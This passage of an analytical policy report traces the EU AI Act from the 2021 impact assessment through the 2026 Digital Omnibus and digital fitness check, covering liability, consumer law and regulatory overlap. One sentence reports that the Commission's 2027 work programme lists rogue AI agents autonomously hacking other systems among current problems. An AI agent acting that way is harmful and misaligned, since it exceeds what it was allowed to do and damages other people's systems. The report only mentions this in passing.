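In December 2020 the Commission's quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), at first gave a negative opinion on the draft. It found that the draft dealt mainly with the legal form of each option and too little with its content. It also found that officials had not firmly justified the four practices they wanted to ban, or explained how anyone could reliably identify high-risk systems if AI was as unpredictable as they said. The Board asked how the law would fit with the liability initiative, and whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market.

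Negative opinions were common in 2020, when the Board gave one in 46% of cases, according to IEU Monitoring, a website that follows EU affairs. The European Commission requires a positive opinion, with or without reservations, before a proposal with an impact assessment can go forward. Officials rewrote the draft and resubmitted it in February 2021, and the Board approved it on 22 March, a month before the Commission published the proposal.

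The Regulatory Scrutiny Board still complained that the report did not justify its cost figures or explain where they departed from the outside study. The report gave no figures for the benefits, and its summary table describes the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". The Board did not criticise the lack of an evaluation of existing law in either of its opinions. It asked officials to learn from the United States, China and South Korea, but did not ask how the EU's own equality or consumer laws had worked when applied to AI.

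### Whether this was the mapping the group had asked for

The proposal reports no such evaluation either. The heading of the third chapter of the European Commission's memorandum includes "Results of ex-post evaluations", but the text begins with the public consultation and never discusses evaluations. The most likely explanation is that officials saw nothing to evaluate because the AI Act replaced no earlier law. On the wider reading of "evaluate first" in the 2017 guidelines, they should have used evidence of how the older laws had worked or explained why they had not, and the chapter contains no explanation.

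The impact assessment cites the 2018 evaluation of the Product Liability Directive and the 2020 report on the GDPR. The Commission had prepared each as a review of a single law, and neither was a fitness check of the laws that apply to AI.

The Commission still arguably did the mapping in substance, since the group had not asked for a formal fitness check. Across the White Paper, the companion report and the impact assessment, officials listed most of the relevant laws, explained how AI undermined them and asked whether authorities could enforce them. They did this carefully for product safety and civil liability, but covered equality, consumer and data protection law in more general terms. The survey of existing law has no heading for criminal liability or competition, two of the group's seven domains.

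The other reading is that officials were building a case for a law already promised. One piece of evidence is that the Commission's impact assessment and memorandum both cite the ministers' February 2019 request among the calls for legislative action, even though the ministers had asked for a review rather than a law. Officials also looked much harder for gaps in the existing rules than for cases where those rules worked or were needlessly strict.

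The second reading better explains the decision to legislate than the content of the law, which the first explains better. After July 2019 it would have been very awkward for the Commission to conclude that existing law was enough. The analysis still shaped the proposal. Under the White Paper, an AI system would generally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. By 2021 the Commission had replaced this test with a list of specific uses and a separate category for the safety components of products. The proposal's emphasis on record-keeping and developers' duties also addresses weaknesses that officials had found in the older laws.

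### One horizontal law and the warning about sectoral rules

The group had warned against cumulative regulation at the sectoral level, and a single law addressed this directly in one respect. A company selling similar software to hospitals, banks and employers would face one definition of AI and one set of requirements. The group had also warned against prescriptive rules. The European Commission described the requirements as principle-based, which addressed that warning at least on paper. Developers could choose their own technical solutions or follow standards, much as under the New Approach.

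However, the AI Act would give companies in already regulated sectors another law to comply with. For the maker of a program that reads X-rays, for instance, it would be the third. The Commission tried to limit the burden by having the body that already examines a medical device check the AI requirements in the same procedure. This avoids a second inspection, but the company still has to do the extra work on data, records and human oversight.

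The Commission also continued to revise sectoral law. It proposed a new Machinery Regulation on the same day as the AI Act and planned to revise the general product safety rules and the law on liability. It intended each to cover something different. For example, the AI Act would deal with the risks of the AI system itself, and the machinery rules with fitting that system safely into a machine. The impact assessment could only predict whether manufacturers would be able to separate the two in practice.

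## The AI Act and the return to reviewing existing law, 2021 to 2026

The European Parliament and the Council spent more than three years negotiating the Commission's proposal. They adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024 and it entered into force on 1 August, though most of its duties were to start later. Meanwhile, the EU rewrote several of the older laws that the expert group had wanted evaluated. By November 2025, the Commission was asking whether the old and new rules still worked together.

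### What the Act took from the expert group

The Act grades AI by risk, as the group had proposed. It bans a few practices and sets detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that rank emergency patients. Some other systems must meet transparency rules. For example, a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine. The Act adds no rules for the rest, such as programs that suggest films.

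The group had called for a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals, but the Act prohibits social scoring only where it leads to treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. The Act's duties for high-risk systems follow the Ethics Guidelines fairly closely. Developers must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. Lawmakers left environmental wellbeing mostly to voluntary codes.

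They also partly restored the compulsory assessment of effects on fundamental rights that the Commission had rejected in 2021. The group had private-sector systems in mind, but the duty in the Act applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services. It also covers companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses recruitment software does not have this duty, although the software itself is classed as high-risk.

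In *Recital 27* of the AI Act (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the numbered reasons at the start of the law, lawmakers summarise all seven requirements from the Ethics Guidelines and say they should serve as a basis for codes of conduct. They call them "non-binding ethical principles", although the group had called them requirements. The recital does not mention the 2019 Recommendations, and the Act does not seem to cite them anywhere else. Laws seldom credit policy advice, so the omission is not evidence that lawmakers ignored the Recommendations. But it is hard to trace any one provision to the group, since the Commission was also thinking in terms of risk by the time of its White Paper.

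### Rules for general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal classified an AI system by its intended purpose, which suits software sold for a single job. A large language model can write code, summarise a contract or compare job applicants, so it has no single purpose. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have had to meet every requirement for a high-risk system without knowing how the developer had trained or tested the model.

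Negotiators in the Council raised the problem in late 2021, and the release of ChatGPT a year later made it urgent. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models to the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable. Developers of these models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious dangers, and report serious incidents. The Commission did not assess the costs or benefits of these duties in 2021, because they were not in its proposal.

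A legal mapping completed in 2019 would have missed much of this. The group's seven domains did not include copyright, which became one of the main disputes over general-purpose models. Officials would also have looked at AI in each field of law separately, whereas a single developer's general-purpose model may have thousands of uses across every field. Other findings would have stayed useful, because it mattered as much in 2024 as in 2019 whether liability law covered software and whether an inspector could find out how a system had reached a decision.

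### Repairs to the older laws

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly treats software as a product. It would help the cyclist hit by a self-driving car with nearly every difficulty she faced under the old directive. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over test results and driving logs. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect was likely, the court can presume the defect unless the manufacturer disproves it. The same applies to the link between the defect and her injury. The manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or poor cybersecurity.

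The EU evaluated its old Product Liability Directive in 2018 and then replaced it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. It covers only products that go on sale after that date, so nobody can yet judge how well it works.

The Commission's second liability proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have mattered to a job applicant rejected by biased software, because product liability covers harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, none of which she has suffered. The directive would have given her access to evidence about a high-risk system and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the fault caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The applicant can still use equality law, but it shifts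 the burden of proof to the employer only after she has found facts that suggest discrimination.

The Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an outside body to check certain safety components that learn from data. The AI Act was to cover many of the same components, and in 2021 the Commission expected that manufacturers could keep the two laws' requirements separate. In June 2026 lawmakers changed the AI Act rather than rely on that expectation. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) lists "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety" among the results. The Act's high-risk rules had not yet applied to any machine, so lawmakers were acting on a forecast of duplication.

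The Commission came closest to following the group's suggested order of work in consumer law. It began a fitness check of three consumer directives in 2022 and published the results in October 2024. It found the directives still relevant and necessary but only partly effective online, where enforcement was weak and traders and authorities were unsure what the law required. The problems included "dark patterns" (designs that steer people into choices they did not mean to make), addictive features, advertising that exploits personal weaknesses, and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

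The Commission estimated that harmful online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, while complying with consumer law cost businesses at most €737 million. These figures suggest that the problem is large, but they do not justify any particular new rule. The first figure measures the harm that remains despite existing law, and neither shows how much of that harm a new law would prevent.

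In November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which draws on the fitness check. Duball (2026) reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that the proposal covers dark patterns, personalised advertising to minors and limits on AI chatbot interactions. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, said that national authorities had not found the existing law clear and solid enough to act on. In 2019 the group had asked for this kind of evidence on enforcement. Collecting it took time, and the proposal came more than four years after the check began, whereas von der Leyen had promised AI legislation within 100 days.

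### The evidence on overlap

*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the Parliament's industry committee, is the most detailed study of how the AI Act fits with the EU's other digital laws. It concludes that each law is well targeted but that together they create significant complexity. For example, a company may have to report the same cyber incident under more than one law, and a very large online platform may have to carry out two separate risk assessments. Graux and colleagues expect small firms to suffer most, since large multinationals can better absorb the cost.

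One of their main examples is that some users of AI must carry out two assessments. Under the GDPR, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must assess the risks of processing their personal data. Under the AI Act, it must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, which means describing how it will use the system, which groups might suffer, how staff will oversee the scores and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It must send this second assessment to the authority that supervises AI in its sector, but the data protection authority needs to see the first only if a high risk remains. Graux and colleagues point out that the two assessments differ in scope, supervision and procedure, and that this causes duplication and uncertainty.

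The 2024 Act lets the bank rely on its data protection assessment for any point that assessment already covers. The second assessment may also find something the first missed. For example, a data protection officer could be satisfied that the bank's data are accurate and secure but give little thought to whether the model turns down people from one district more often than others. Graux and colleagues recommend that authorities recognise one assessment for the purposes of the other and issue joint guidance, with light amendments later and a broader consolidation of digital law in the long term. They do not propose abolishing either assessment.

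The high-risk rules did not yet apply when the study came out, so no bank had carried out both assessments as a legal duty, and the duplication could only be inferred from the texts. The committee wanted to know how much the laws interfered with each other, and the study was also meant to help build a competitive AI industry. It left out liability, equality and general consumer law. It therefore covers rather little of what the group wanted mapped, since the group had asked how well the older laws protected people from AI.

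In 2024, Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, argued that the Act is not truly risk-based, because lawmakers set the risk categories with little empirical evidence and without weighing the benefits of AI against its dangers. Ebers also objected that the Act adds a second set of duties where older laws already deal with the same risk.

The complaint about evidence is fair, because the Commission conceded in 2021 that it could not readily quantify the risks to fundamental rights. The complaint about duplication is strong for machines and other products already covered by detailed safety law, but weaker for recruitment or credit scoring, where the Act mostly fills gaps in developers' duties and record-keeping that the Commission had found in 2021.

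Smuha argues that courts and regulators can still make more use of the older laws, as they did in the Dutch and Finnish cases that the Commission cited in 2021. This could be an argument for fewer new rules, but some new rules would make the older laws easier to apply. Courts and regulators can only apply equality law to software if they can find out what it did, and the AI Act's record-keeping duties would help them do that.

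### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act before most of it had taken effect. This was one of two "omnibus" proposals in a package, each a proposal that changes several laws at once. The other would amend the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive, the Data Act and cybersecurity law, and repeal four other laws. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of either, and instead accompanied them with its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

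The EU changed the AI Act mainly because the high-risk rules were about to apply without the standards that companies needed to comply with them. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament records that they missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The kind of principle-based regulation the group preferred depends on such standards to make its requirements concrete.

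The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on its own decision that enough standards and guidance were ready. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the rules would have applied six or twelve months after that decision, or by one of two final dates at the latest. Companies would not have known the date until the Commission acted. Parliament and Council dropped this mechanism and, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, fixed the dates in the law.

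The Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. They entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
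| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one test environment ("sandbox") for AI in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Two new bans | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new bans cover tools that create fake nude images of real people and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material, so not all the changes favoured industry. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the changes expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, and give companies a wider legal basis for processing data to detect bias. A developer checking whether software disadvantages an ethnic minority may need data on ethnicity, to which the GDPR normally applies especially strict rules. In 2019 the group had worried that data protection law might be too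 rigid for researchers, a related but broader problem.

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law scholar who considers the Act too burdensome, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. This is largely true of the high-risk duties, most of which will apply later in much the same form. Companies and regulators may still need that time, because few standards exist.

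The other proposal, which includes the changes to the GDPR, has moved more slowly. Member states agreed their position on 22 October 2026, and McGrath hoped that the Parliament would settle its own in the first quarter of 2027. Duball reports that Kai Zenner, an adviser in the Parliament, expected it to take longer. Final negotiations had not begun by late November, so the GDPR is unchanged for now. One of the disputed points is the definition of personal data, which determines the scope of the whole law.

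### The digital fitness check

The Commission opened a "digital fitness check" the day it proposed the omnibus. The check is meant to analyse how the EU's digital rules interact, what they cost businesses in combination, and how well they support competitiveness, values and fundamental rights, according to the description quoted in Europalov's *Digital egnethetskontroll*. Agence Europe's *European Commission seeking views* (2025) reports that the Commission had already compared the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, with some fifty other laws.

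This was the first exercise since 2019 to carry the formal label and cover so many of the laws that matter for AI. It addresses the group's worry about cumulative rules better than its request for a mapping, because it mainly examines how the laws affect businesses and one another. The order is also odd. The Commission calls the check the second stage of its simplification plan, after the omnibus, so it proposed amendments first and began the broad evaluation alongside them. Under its own "evaluate first" principle, the evaluation should have come before the amendments, although the Commission could argue that the AI Act's deadlines left no time.

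The consultation closed on 11 March 2026. The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported that the call for evidence drew slightly under 200 submissions and that the scope of the exercise was still unclear. The Commission does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, but in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, it promised to look for ways to simplify digital rules further. The programme also lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among current problems. Henna Virkkunen, the vice-president in charge of technology, intends to continue a "deep cleaning" of digital legislation, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*.

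Industry bodies support the check and want it to go further than the omnibus. In *Digital Fitness Check of the European Commission*, the German digital industry association Bitkom asks for targeted action wherever laws overlap. CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby for large technology companies, wants a moratorium on new regulation and compulsory impact assessments when lawmakers make major changes late in negotiations. The assessment requirement would have applied to the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. McGrath makes a milder case for simplification, which he says is about removing duplication and "does not mean deregulation".

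Civil society groups doubt that. Liberties (2026), a network of civil liberties organisations, objects to treating fundamental rights as "bureaucratic burdens" and wants the EU to enforce its existing laws properly before it considers changing them. This is reasonable, because a rule that nobody enforces can look useless in an evaluation when the fault lies with the authorities. But better enforcement would not help a company that owes two authorities slightly different reports on the same incident. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique takes a middle position in its *Consultation "Digital Fitness Check"* (2026), which accepts that the combined rules have become complex and asks for more coherence without deregulation.

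Like CCIA Europe, Liberties asks for thorough impact assessments, and each side presumably expects the evidence to favour it. Neither seems to rely on the expert group's 2019 advice. CCIA Europe cites the 2024 reports on Europe's competitiveness and single market by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, two former Italian prime ministers, while Liberties appeals to the rights in the EU's founding law.
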